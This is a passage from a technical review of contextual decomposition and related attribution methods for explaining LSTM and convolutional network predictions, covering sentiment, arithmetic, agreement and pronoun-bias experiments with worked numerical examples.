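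In a similar experiment with longer phrases, Murdoch and colleagues used the human labels in SST to find reviews in which a phrase one third to two thirds of the review's length had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. In one of them, the first half praises the actress Robin Tunney and the second complains about her choices. Only CD scored the first half as positive.

Their measure of separation is a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

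$$D = \max_s \big[F_{\text{neg}}(s) - F_{\text{pos}}(s)\big]$$

$F_{\text{neg}}(s)$ is the fraction of negative phrases that score $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{pos}}(s)$ is the same for positive phrases. CD's value of 0.74 means that, at the best cutoff, the two fractions differ by 74 percentage points, for example 84% and 10%. Cell decomposition got 0 because it scored negative phrases higher than positive ones.

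The best cutoff doesn't have to be zero, so a method can do well on this measure and still get many signs wrong. The signs matter to anyone reading a coloured heat map. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

This is plausibly because integrated gradients and cell decomposition distribute the whole output over the words. If "but" and what follows it turn a review negative, these methods may have to attribute some of that change to the words before "but". CD can assign it to the context part instead.

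Both experiments check whether a phrase's score matches its sentiment out of context, which favours CD because CD is designed to measure what a phrase contributes by itself. Leave one out measures the effect of removing the phrase, and by that measure a neutral score for "favorite" may be correct. Its weaker result is a good reason not to use the method to find opposing phrases, but doesn't show that the method misdescribes the network.

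### Negation

Murdoch and colleagues next searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words in which the parse tree joins a negation to something positive or negative. They used a list of eleven negation words, including "not", "lacks" and "never". For each phrase, they computed the interaction score between the negation and the part it negates. Of the other methods they compared, only leave one out could produce such scores.

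CD's interaction scores separated phrases that negate criticism ("isn't a bad film") from phrases that negate praise ("isn't very interesting"). Both groups lay towards the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases, so negation was among the strongest interactions CD found. With leave one out, the two groups overlapped around zero. The reversed sign of leave one out's interaction scores can't explain the overlap, since flipping every sign wouldn't remove it.

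This is probably the best evidence in the 2018 paper that CD captures something the LSTM has learned. If the network only added up word effects, the interaction scores should be close to zero and shouldn't vary with the direction of the negation. However, the direction came from the human label of the phrase, and the experiment doesn't check how often the LSTM's own output changed direction.

Murdoch and colleagues also used the vector $\beta_T$ as it is before the final layer turns it into class scores. They averaged it over all occurrences of each word and each two-part interaction, then found the nearest neighbours of these averages by the angle between vectors. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". They call this result anecdotal. It suggests that $\beta_T$ contains usable information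 about sentiment, which is to be expected of the hidden state of a network trained only on sentiment.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect, and faithful if it correctly describes how the network arrived at its output. The experiments so far compare CD with regression coefficients or human labels, so they mostly measure plausibility. Hao (2020) points out in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* that if a method marks a word as important in a network nobody understands, we can't tell whether the network relied on the word or the method made a mistake.

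The two properties can conflict. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) studied another LSTM trained on SST, which sorts text into five classes from very negative to very positive. Given two-word phrases made of a negation and a strongly negative word, the LSTM rated 81% as negative, 18% as very negative and 1% as neutral. It has evidently not learned that a negation reverses a negative word, so a faithful explanation of its rating for a phrase like "never awful" would show no reversal and would match human labels poorly.

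Arras and colleagues object to the 2018 tests on similar grounds. The regression ignores word order, which the LSTM can use, and the people who labelled the phrases in SST did not see the rest of the sentence. The objection is a little too strong, because CD is meant to exclude the influence of the rest of the sentence, so a label given out of context is a sensible comparison. But a match with the label still doesn't show what the network did.

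### Adding and subtracting

Testing faithfulness requires a task where the correct scores are known in advance. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers, $n_a$ and $n_b$, hidden in a longer sequence. Each step of the sequence has two slots. Most steps have a random number in the first slot, which the network should ignore. Two steps, at random positions, have $n_a$ and $n_b$ in the second slot. The answer is $n_a + n_b$ for addition and $n_a - n_b$ for subtraction, so the correct scores are $n_a$ and $n_b$, or $n_a$ and $-n_b$, with zero for all other steps.

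An LSTM with one memory cell and 17 parameters can learn either task. Arras and colleagues collected 50 accurate networks for each and computed the scores on 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

CD's main competitor here was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to what they added to the sum:

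$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance that has reached unit $j$, $z_i w_{ij}$ is what input $i$ added to that unit, $z_j$ is the unit's total, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the words. There are several possible rules for dividing relevance between a gate and the value it multiplies. LRP-all assigns all the relevance to the value.

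On addition, CD, LRP-all, occlusion and gradient times input were all nearly perfect, with correlations above 0.999. Subtraction gave very different results:

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of total score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP-all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
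| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| CD | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

CD's correlation with the first number has the wrong sign on average. The two correlations also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.29. Arras and colleagues compared the sum of the two numbers' CD scores with the network's output and found a mean squared error of 0.05. Scores of zero for both numbers would have given about the same error, since the average square of the correct answer is 0.042.

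Addition doesn't depend on order, so an LSTM can solve it by writing each number into the cell as it arrives. For subtraction, the network has to use its gates to treat a number differently depending on whether another came before it. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates saturate (sit close to 0 or 1) and that CD then divides their values badly.

CD's rules may explain part of the failure. When only one of the two numbers is in focus, CD assigns any interaction between them to the context part, so its score for the second number need not equal $-n_b$. But this doesn't explain why CD gave half of the total score to numbers that don't affect the answer.

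An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the candidate update has a constant value of 0.5, all of it from the bias. The input gate gets +4 from its bias and −8 from one of the numbers to be ignored. The gate is then σ(−4) = 0.018, so almost nothing enters the cell. CD gives the gate's bias a share of σ(4) = 0.982 and the number a share of −0.964. The rule for products of a phrase share and a bias share then makes the number's phrase part −0.964 × 0.5 = −0.482 and the context part 0.982 × 0.5 = 0.491. CD has given the number a large negative score for keeping the gate shut, although the cell has changed by only 0.009. This score arguably describes the mechanism correctly, but it is wrong as a measure of which numbers the output depends on.

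LRP-all avoids the problem by never crediting a gate, but as a result it would assign the whole 0.205 in the one-unit "not good" example to "good" and nothing to "not", just as cell decomposition does. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in a simplified LSTM trained to predict the final reward in a simple game, where coins count only after the player has picked up a money bag. LRP-all gave the money bag no credit because the bag affected the prediction only through the input gate. LRP rules that let some relevance pass through the gate did credit the bag. The experiment did not include CD.

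Arras and colleagues acknowledge in the same work that LRP-all also got worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more than one memory cell. Some of the people who ran these comparisons had themselves proposed LRP-all in 2017. Neither fact makes CD's result on subtraction any better. Arras and colleagues describe the task as a necessary but not sufficient test. This seems right, because a network with a single memory cell is about as simple as an LSTM can get.

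### Networks built by hand

Even when the correct answer is known, a trained network may reach it in an unexpected way. Hao removed this uncertainty by setting the parameters of several LSTMs by hand. One of the tasks is to decide whether a string contains certain letters in a certain order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. In "aacb", the answer depends on both "a"s and the "b", but not the "c". Hao built two networks that solve this task perfectly, one that uses counters and one that moves between a fixed set of states. The heat maps for the two networks differed, and some highlighted the "c" or missed an "a". All five methods in the study, including LRP, occlusion and integrated gradients, produced wrong heat maps for at least some of the networks.

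Hao did not test CD, but one of the networks is simple enough to work out on paper. It decides whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s. A large constant holds all the gates open, and the single cell goes up by tanh(0.5) = 0.462 for each "a" and down by the same amount for each "b". After "aaab" the cell holds 0.924, and the logit is tanh(0.924) = 0.728. With one "a" in focus, that letter's phrase part of the cell is 0.462 and the context part is also 0.462, so its CD score is

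$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(0.462) + \tanh(0.924) - \tanh(0.462)\big] = 0.364$$

For the "b", the phrase part is −0.462 and the context part is 1.386, which gives −0.293. Hao expected scores of opposite sign and roughly equal size, so CD passes. This agrees with its success on addition, since neither counting nor addition depends on order. The task with "a" before "b" would be harder, because the network's response to a "b" depends on an earlier "a", and CD would count that interaction as context unless the phrase included both letters.

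### Deleting words

Ordinary text has no known scores, but a method can still be tested by deleting the words it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. Arras and colleagues did this with the five-class LSTM on 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. From sentences that the network had classified correctly, they deleted up to three words, starting with those that most supported the correct class, and measured the fall in accuracy. From misclassified sentences, they deleted the words that most opposed the correct class, which should raise accuracy. They scaled the results so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting words by their occlusion score, measured on the probability, scores 100.

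| Method | Supporting words deleted | Opposing words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, measured on the logit | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |

Arras and colleagues consider the first three equally good at finding supporting words, but CD was somewhat weaker at finding opposing ones. They had slightly changed how the published CD program marks the end of a phrase, which improved CD's results in all their experiments.

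Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, got less favourable results for CD. They deleted the top 20% of words and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. On SST, the drop was 0.384 for CD, 0.441 for leave one out and 0.458 for their own method. On IMDB, which contains complete film reviews, the drops were 0.495, 0.630 and 0.783. CD performed worst on IMDB, but on SST KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored lower, at 0.360. The paper's statement that CD performed worst is therefore true only for IMDB.

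Deletion tests put CD at a disadvantage, although they seem more objective than human labels. Deleting a word removes both its own contribution and its interactions with other words, but CD's score for the word excludes those interactions. In the earlier "not interesting" example, a method that correctly gave "interesting" its own score of +2 would do worse on the test, because deleting the word raises the positive logit. Occlusion has an advantage because it ranks words by almost exactly the quantity that the test measures. Since these experiments delete single words in order of their individual scores, they provide little evidence about CD's scores for phrases.

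Deletion also produces broken sentences. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead replaced words with fluent alternatives written by a language model. The rankings of attribution methods were consistent across different generators, but not across simpler ways of replacing words. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey that includes papers up to 2025, still describes the evaluation of explanations as immature.

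More recent comparisons use large language models and omit CD. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masks words in the input of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compares methods based on gradients, attention and decomposition, but not CD. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also reports no results for CD. On one of its faithfulness measures, random attribution scores for IMDB reviews reached 0.707 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The best method reached 0.745, and three established methods, including gradient times input, did worse than random.

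## Changing which interactions count as the phrase's own

CD gives every cross-term with a context factor to the context part. Jumelet and colleagues objected that this discards information that the phrase supplied and a later word only let through. They were studying, among other things, how LSTM language models, which predict the next word of a text, get grammatical agreement right. After "The boys near the car", the verb must be "greet", not "greets". Only "boys" determines the verb's form, but the network has to keep that information while it reads "near the car", and those words help set the gates that keep it.

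An invented example shows how much of a word's contribution CD can assign to the context. Suppose "boys" contributes 0.8 to one entry of the cell state. For each of the next three words, "near the car", the forget gate is 0.95, of which 0.6 comes from the bias and 0.35 from the context. The LSTM keeps 0.8 × 0.95³ = 0.69 of the contribution. With "boys" in focus, CD multiplies by the bias share alone and keeps 0.8 × 0.6³ = 0.17. It assigns the remaining 0.51 or so to the context, although "near the car" added nothing about number and only held the gate open.

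### Gates and sources

Jumelet and colleagues also thought it would be wrong to credit the phrase with everything its interactions produce. To divide the credit, they took a rule called LRP-all from *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017). Every product in an LSTM multiplies a gate by some other value, which that paper calls the source. LRP-all credits only the source, on the intuition that the size of the product already reflects the gate's effect.

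In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues added a mathematical argument based on measuring contributions as changes from a nearby point where the function is zero. A product σ(a) · tanh(b) is zero only at b = 0, because a sigmoid never reaches zero. The shortest way to reach a zero is therefore to change the source, tanh(b), while keeping the gate, σ(a), fixed. The argument is exact only if the source has no tanh, because tanh levels off and the first-order term then no longer matches the value to be divided.

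Experiments support this too. In the addition task, where LRP-all was nearly perfect, Arras and colleagues tried other ways of dividing a product. Giving half the credit to the gate produced correlations of only 0.29 and 0.51 with the two numbers, and dividing the credit in proportion to the values being multiplied produced 0.01 and 0.10.

### Four interaction sets

The generalised contextual decomposition (GCD) of Jumelet and colleagues leaves the choice of rule to the user. An interaction set is a list of the kinds of cross-term that go to the phrase part. They define three new sets besides the original one:

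| Cross-term (gate share × source share) | Original | IN | Intercept-only | Without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase × phrase | β | β | β | β |
| Phrase × bias, either way round | β | β | β | γ |
| Context × phrase | γ | β | β | β |
| Phrase × context | γ | γ | γ | γ |
| Bias × bias | γ | β inside the phrase | β | γ |

They use "intercept" for the network's learned biases $b$, to avoid confusion with bias in the social sense. Products of context with context, or of context with a bias, go to γ in all four sets.

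**IN** is meant to capture what comes from inside the phrase. It differs from the original set in two ways. A product now counts toward the phrase if the context supplies the gate and the phrase supplies the source. The product of two biases also counts, but only while the current word is in the phrase. On those steps the phrase part receives 8 of the 15 cross-terms instead of 5. Adding them up gives a simpler formula than the original one:

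$$\beta^c_t = f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g^\beta + i^\beta \odot g^b + [\,i^b \odot g^b\,]$$

Here $g^\beta$ and $i^\beta$ include the current word if it is in focus, and the term in brackets applies only inside the phrase. The forget gate is no longer split, so the value for "boys" stays at 0.69. In the earlier forgetting example, the phrase's part was 1.4 even though the cell held only 0.2. The phrase's part is now 0.2.

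**The intercept-only set** puts no word in focus. The phrase part starts from the network's initial states and accumulates what the biases add to the cell. The words of the sentence affect this part only through the gates. The result estimates what the network would predict from its built-in tendencies.

**The set without intercepts** keeps a phrase's products with itself and with context gates, but drops every product that involves a bias.

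### The output gate and the order of the inputs

Jumelet and colleagues divide the output gate like the others and count its phrase and bias shares:

$$\beta_t = (o^\beta + o^b) \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t)$$

The paper's printed equation omits the tanh. More oddly, the formula leaves out the context's share of the output gate, and the paper gives no amended version for IN. The paper justifies IN by arguing that intervening words determine when the information about number should surface, and in an LSTM the output gate largely controls that timing. Applying the gate-and-source rule here too would restore the full output gate, which is how Murdoch and colleagues treated it.

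They also average the activation shares over all orders of the inputs, because they think putting the bias first gives it too large a share. They noticed how much this mattered only after peer review, so their final numbers differ from those the reviewers saw, and the appendix includes both.

The largest changes are in the set without intercepts. For sentences with a singular subject, the subject alone gave the correct verb in 8% to 15% of cases when the bias went first and 61% to 76% when all orders were used. This is probably because a bias that goes first takes a larger share of each gate. Dropping all bias products then removes most of the phrase part, leaving little to offset the final layer's tendency toward plural verbs.

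### Agreement across a distracting noun

The network under study is a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia. It outputs a logit for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, so CD can score a phrase's contribution to "greet" and to "greets" separately. The phrase and context parts pass from the first layer to the second as well as forward in time. Each sentence starts from the states the network reaches after processing a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which worked better than starting from zeros.

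Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, had built the test sentences from templates. Their NounPP sentences have the form "The boys near the car greet", with a second noun between the subject and the verb. Each noun can be singular or plural, which gives four conditions of 600 sentences each. The network passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

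Jumelet and colleagues first computed what fraction of the verb's logit came from each earlier word. For plural verbs, the plural subject contributed the most. For singular verbs, the subject contributed surprisingly little, and words without grammatical number contributed a good deal.

They then repeated the test using only the phrase part of the logits. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs, and the figures in brackets exclude the bias that the final layer adds to each word's logit.

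| Subject, second noun | Whole network | Subject only (IN) | Intercept-only | Subject, without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 (99.7) | 99.8 (99.8) | 72.7 (88.7) |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 (99.3) | 98.8 (99.8) | 60.5 (83.5) |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 (100) | 0.0 (0.0) | 100 (100) |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 (99.3) | 7.0 (0.5) | 99.8 (100) |

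In the intercept-only column, where no word is in focus, the decomposed network almost always predicts the singular verb, so it is nearly always right for singular subjects and nearly always wrong for plural ones. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and a plural verb only when given explicit evidence for one.

The plural subject supplies that evidence very reliably. The effect is clearest when a name comes between subject and verb, as in "The women near John remember". The full network favours the correct verb form in only 68.9% of these sentences, while the plural subject's contribution alone favours it in 98.3%.

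Accounting for the final layer's bias weakens the case that singular subjects matter less. When only the subject counts, the figure drops from 99.2% to 93.0%, which Jumelet and colleagues take to mean that the network relies on information from elsewhere in the sentence. But without the bias, the subject alone reaches 99.7%, so it favors the right verb almost every time, though sometimes too weakly to overcome the bias. An asymmetry remains, because removing all the intercept products lowers the singular figures to 88.7% and 83.5% while the plural ones stay at 100%.

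The paper also describes the set without intercepts as showing a "strong preference towards plural verbs". This was true with the bias first, but it is not true with all orders, where the decomposed network still chooses the singular verb for most singular subjects. The singular default remains under both orderings.

Frequency cannot explain the singular default, because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues had noted that singular subjects were harder for the network to carry past a second noun than plural ones, and thought it might instead default to the more frequent plural. Both accounts can be right, since the preference for common words is in the final layer's bias, which is higher on average for plural verbs, and the singular default is in the biases of the gates.

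Lakretz and colleagues also have evidence that singular number is more than a default. They fixed the network's units at zero, one at a time. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun from 87.2% to 54.2%, about chance. Disabling another lowered accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun from 92.0% to 48.0%. If the network defaulted to the singular whenever it had no plural subject, it wouldn't need a unit to store singular number. It seems to need explicit evidence for both singular and plural, at least when a plural noun intervenes.

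### He and she

For the second study, on pronouns, Jumelet and colleagues took sentence templates from WinoBias, a collection that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018 to test for gender stereotypes. A typical sentence begins "The father likes the woman, because", and either "he" or "she" can follow. Since neither pronoun is the right answer, Jumelet and colleagues examined which earlier words raise the logit of each pronoun instead of measuring accuracy.

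They made one version of the corpus with unambiguous nouns, such as "king" and "bride", and another with jobs that have a stereotypical gender, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each version has four conditions, one for each combination of subject and object gender, with 500 sentences per condition. The table gives the percentage of sentences with unambiguous nouns in which "he" scored higher than "she". The figures in brackets again exclude the final layer's bias.

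| Subject, object | Whole network | Subject only | Object only | Intercept-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 (93.2) | 100 (97.8) | 100 (93.2) |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 100 (86.4) | 47.2 (0.8) | 100 (96.0) |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 (0.6) | 100 (97.2) | 100 (98.0) |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 (0.8) | 88.8 (1.2) | 100 (92.2) |

The intercepts alone favour "he" in every condition. The final layer adds to this with a bias of 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a difference of 1.66 that multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5.3. In sentences with two women, neither noun alone is usually strong enough to overcome this preference, but the whole network chooses "he" only 1.2% of the time.

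With stereotyped jobs, the evidence for "she" nearly disappears. The whole network predicts "he" over "she" in 84.6% of sentences about two people in stereotypically female jobs, and in all sentences about two people in stereotypically male ones. Even without the final layer's bias, a stereotypically female subject favours "he" in about three quarters of cases.

Jumelet and colleagues interpret the results for unambiguous nouns as successful anaphora resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. This interpretation goes further than the evidence. The nouns do shift the prediction toward the expected pronoun, but a simple association between "bride" and "she" would have the same effect, even in a network that did not track whom the pronoun refers to.

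One of their measures can also make a noun seem to favour one pronoun when it doesn't. They divide the noun's contribution to each pronoun's logit by that pronoun's full logit, then subtract the result for "she" from the result for "he". Suppose a noun adds 2 to both logits, and the totals are 12 for "he" and 10.34 for "she" because of the final layer's bias. The noun's share is then 0.167 for "he" and 0.193 for "she", which suggests that it favours "she" although it raises both logits equally. This division could partly explain their finding that female nouns had a clearer effect than male ones.

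Here the default is "he", which occurs nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text, whereas for verbs the default was the rarer form. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that frequency doesn't directly determine the default, though they say establishing this would require testing a wider range of models. They report similar results for one other language model.

### When the answer depends on the set

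The new sets were useful for studying grammar, but IN would be a poor choice for the purpose CD was invented for. In the one-unit example from earlier, "not" lowers the input gate when the LSTM reads "good". IN counts the cross-term between the two words, −0.321, toward "good", because "good" is the source and "not" only the gate:

| Phrase in focus | Original set | IN |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.526 | 0.205 |
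| "not" | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| **Interaction score** | **−0.321** | **0** |

The negation disappears because, in the cell update, IN assigns the product of one word's gate share and another word's source share to the source word, whether or not the other word is also in focus. Putting the two words together therefore adds no new product. Some interaction can still come from shifts in the activation shares or from the output gate, but IN removes the mechanism that made the original CD sensitive to negation.

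The rule for products of two biases has its own drawback. In the earlier example of a number that shuts the input gate, CD scored the number at −0.482, although the cell changed by only 0.009. If the number is the current word, IN adds the bias product of 0.491 and gives the correct score of 0.009. But a word that had no effect on any gate would then score 0.491 simply because it was the current word when the bias product was added to the cell.

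The same network and sentence can therefore give very different scores, even though each decomposition adds up to the logit. Jumelet and colleagues regard this as a strength. They distinguish data-driven methods, which show what a network did with an input, from hypothesis-driven ones, which test a specific idea about its behaviour. Choosing the interaction set makes a data-driven method partly hypothesis-driven. The intercept-only set, for instance, tests whether the biases favour one form of the verb.

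This defence is convincing for questions like that one, where the question determines the set and the answer compares conditions. It doesn't help someone who has a single review and wants to know what the word "good" contributed, because that question doesn't determine a set.

Jumelet and colleagues describe their test as pruning information and say that it shows a strong causal relation between plural subjects and verbs. But the LSTM still reads the whole sentence. The information is pruned afterwards, from the decomposition, and the result depends on the rules for dividing gates and products. Lakretz and colleagues experimented on the network itself by switching off a unit, which changes what the network computes. A causal claim is safer when both kinds of evidence agree, which they do for plural subjects but only partly for singular ones.

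### The diagnnose library

Jumelet and colleagues put their code into diagnnose, an open-source library that also contains the agreement sentences and their version of the pronoun corpus. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) describes a later version of the library that no longer needs separate equations for each type of network. It attaches a list of contributions to every array of numbers, and these contributions add up to the array. Whenever the network adds, multiplies or applies a function, the library updates the contributions along with the values. For functions, it can compute Shapley values exactly or estimate them from a random sample of orders of the contributions.

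For CD, the diagNNose library runs the network once per word and once more for the biases. The documentation of its *attribute* module lists a setting for which part receives a function's value at zero, such as the sigmoid's 0.5. In the single-word passes, the code assigns both that value and the biases to the context part. The 2019 paper kept the biases separate, so the library's scores may not match the paper's.

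As a demonstration, Jumelet tested the LSTM and three transformers, a newer type of network, on the same agreement sentences. Sentences with a plural subject and a name before the verb were the hardest for all four. BERT got 88.4% of them right, the LSTM 68.9%, RoBERTa 65.9% and DistilRoBERTa 32.4%. For "The athletes above Barbara", DistilRoBERTa gave "approves" a higher logit than "approve". Jumelet analyzed this example with the library's Shapley method, which follows all the words at once, rather than with CD, and found that "athletes" contributed too little to outweigh the rest.

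## Extending the decomposition to other networks

CD's original equations describe the gates of an LSTM, which most other networks don't have. Image classifiers, for example, are usually convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image in successive layers before a few ordinary layers produce the logits. In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) rewrote CD as one rule per layer to apply it to these networks.

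They treat the network as a chain of functions that ends in the logits:

$$g(x) = g_L(\dots g_2(g_1(x)))$$

The phrase in focus, which can now also be a patch of pixels, starts out as the phrase part, and the rest of the input as the context part. Each layer's rule takes in two parts and returns two new ones. The only requirement is that they add up to the layer's actual output:

$$\beta_i + \gamma_i = g_i(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1})$$

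Applying the rules in order gives the CD score and takes about as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. A new type of layer needs only one new rule. As with the LSTM, requiring the parts to sum exactly to the output doesn't determine how a rule should divide it.

### Layers that need little choice

A linear or convolutional layer computes $Wx + b$. Applying $W$ to the two parts of the input, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, gives $W\beta$ and $W\gamma$, so the only choice is how to divide the bias $b$ between them.

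Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, multiplies each activation by a number, so CD multiplies both parts of that activation by the same number. This step is rarely needed, because dropout is normally off when people explain a trained network's prediction.

A max-pooling layer passes on the largest of several neighbouring values. Suppose one position has a phrase part of 4 and a context part of −3, and another has a phrase part of 0.5 and a context part of 1.5. The totals are 1 and 2, so the layer passes on 2, and CD passes on the second position's parts, 0.5 and 1.5. Taking the largest phrase part and the largest context part separately would give 4 and 1.5, which add up to 5.5 instead of 2.

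That leaves the bias and the activation function. In most convolutional networks the activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

### Copying the LSTM rules

Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, applied the LSTM rules directly to a network that reads the characters of a word and predicts grammatical features such as number and gender. The network has one layer of filters with ReLUs, followed by max-pooling over the whole word. They split the ReLU's output among its inputs by averaging each input's contribution over all orderings of the inputs, as CD does for a tanh, and assign the bias's share to the context part.

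They checked the method on a task with a known answer. They added an artificial character to the front of Spanish singular words with probability $p$, and to plural words with probability $1-p$. At $p = 1$ the character appeared on every singular word and no plural words, and CD gave it the highest score of any character in every test word. As $p$ fell, the word's real ending contributed more. At $p = 0.5$ the artificial character carried no information, and its contribution became negligible. The scores on unaltered words also matched Spanish grammar. For "económicas", the "a" contributed most to "feminine" and the "s" to "plural".

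Singh and colleagues had independently developed a similar algorithm, but it performed poorly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The heat maps were noisy, and some areas that should not have influenced the prediction got extremely large scores. Dividing the bias differently reduced the noise, and a new ReLU rule removed the extreme scores. The two changes made little difference on their smaller networks for SST and handwritten digits. Singh and colleagues support the changes with heat maps that look more sensible, but they did not measure whether these maps describe the network better.

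### Dividing the bias

The new rule splits the bias in proportion to the absolute size of the two parts, so the phrase gets a fraction $r$ of it and the context gets the rest:

$$r = \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}$$

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = W\beta + r\,b, \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = W\gamma + (1 - r)\,b$$

If $W\beta = 2$, $W\gamma = -1$ and $b = 0.3$, the phrase gets two thirds of the bias and the context gets one third. The phrase's part is then 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the context's part is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, which add up to the layer's output of 1.3.

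When the phrase is the whole input, the context part is zero and the phrase part gets all of the biases. The score of the whole input then equals the logit, which was not true of the original CD for LSTMs. The drawback is that a phrase's share of the bias now depends on the context. For example, if $W\gamma$ were −4 instead of −1, the phrase part would be 2.1.

The rule can also miss an interaction. Suppose a unit receives 2 from each of two words and has a bias of −3. With one word present, its input is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. With both, the input is 1 and the ReLU outputs 1, so the unit detects the combination. But when both words are present and only one is in focus, CD assigns half of the bias to that word, which gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Each word scores 0.5 and the pair scores 1, so the interaction score is zero. A deep network has many such units, and their errors may not all be in the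 same direction, but the example shows that an interaction score of zero doesn't prove that the network merely adds up the words' contributions.

### Two ways to divide a ReLU

For the ReLU, Singh and colleagues replaced the average with a simpler rule. The phrase gets what the ReLU would output for the phrase part alone, and the context gets the remainder:

$$\beta_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}), \qquad \gamma_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

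Suppose the phrase part is 3 and the context part is −5. The total is −2, so the ReLU outputs 0. The new rule gives the phrase 3 and the context −3. Shapley averaging gives the phrase ½[(3 − 0) + (0 − 0)] = 1.5 and the context −1.5. The table adds three other cases, and its last two columns list the phrase's share before the context's.

| Phrase part | Context part | ReLU output | New rule | Shapley averaging |
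|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 | 0 | 3, −3 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| −5 | 3 | 0 | 0, 0 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3, −1 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 0, 2 | −0.5, 2.5 |

In the first row, the unit is off and passes nothing to the next layer, but CD still carries a phrase part of 3 forward, which can raise the final CD score. The contribution that opposes the phrase is counted in the context part. So, as with forgetting in an LSTM, a high CD score doesn't mean that the phrase raised the logit.

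In the second row, the phrase switches off a unit that the context would have switched on. Averaging gives the phrase a negative share, while the new rule gives it zero. Under the new rule, the phrase's part of a ReLU's output is never negative, so a word like "not" can get a negative score only through units that it activates itself. Its suppression of units activated by other words isn't counted until those words are also part of the phrase.

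The paper doesn't explain why the new rule prevented extreme scores, even though it gives the larger shares in the first row. A plausible reason is that later layers normally receive inputs that are zero or positive, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Averaging can send negative phrase parts into these layers, where negative weights turn them into positive contributions that no real input could produce. Under the new rule, the context can affect the phrase part only through the split of the bias and the choice of maximum in the pooling layers, so the phrase part behaves much like an ordinary run of the network on the patch alone. Singh and colleagues compared CD with such a run, setting everything outside the patch to a reference value, and found the two similar in early layers and visibly different in later ones.

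LSTMs use sigmoids and tanhs instead of ReLUs. For LSTM layers, the paper refers to the 2018 decomposition and does not state whether the newer principle replaces the average there. With the earlier inputs of 2 and −1, the phrase would get tanh(2) = 0.964 under the newer principle and 1.244 under the average. The remark that the changes had little effect on the SST model suggests that the choice between them matters less for a small LSTM than for a deep image network.

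### Training a network to ignore something

Because each rule is a differentiable formula, CD scores can also enter the training of a network. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \big\rVert_1$$

Here $x_{i,S}$ is a group of features in training example $i$, $t_{i,S}$ is the score a person thinks the group should have, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One sets $t_{i,S}$ to zero to make the network ignore the group.

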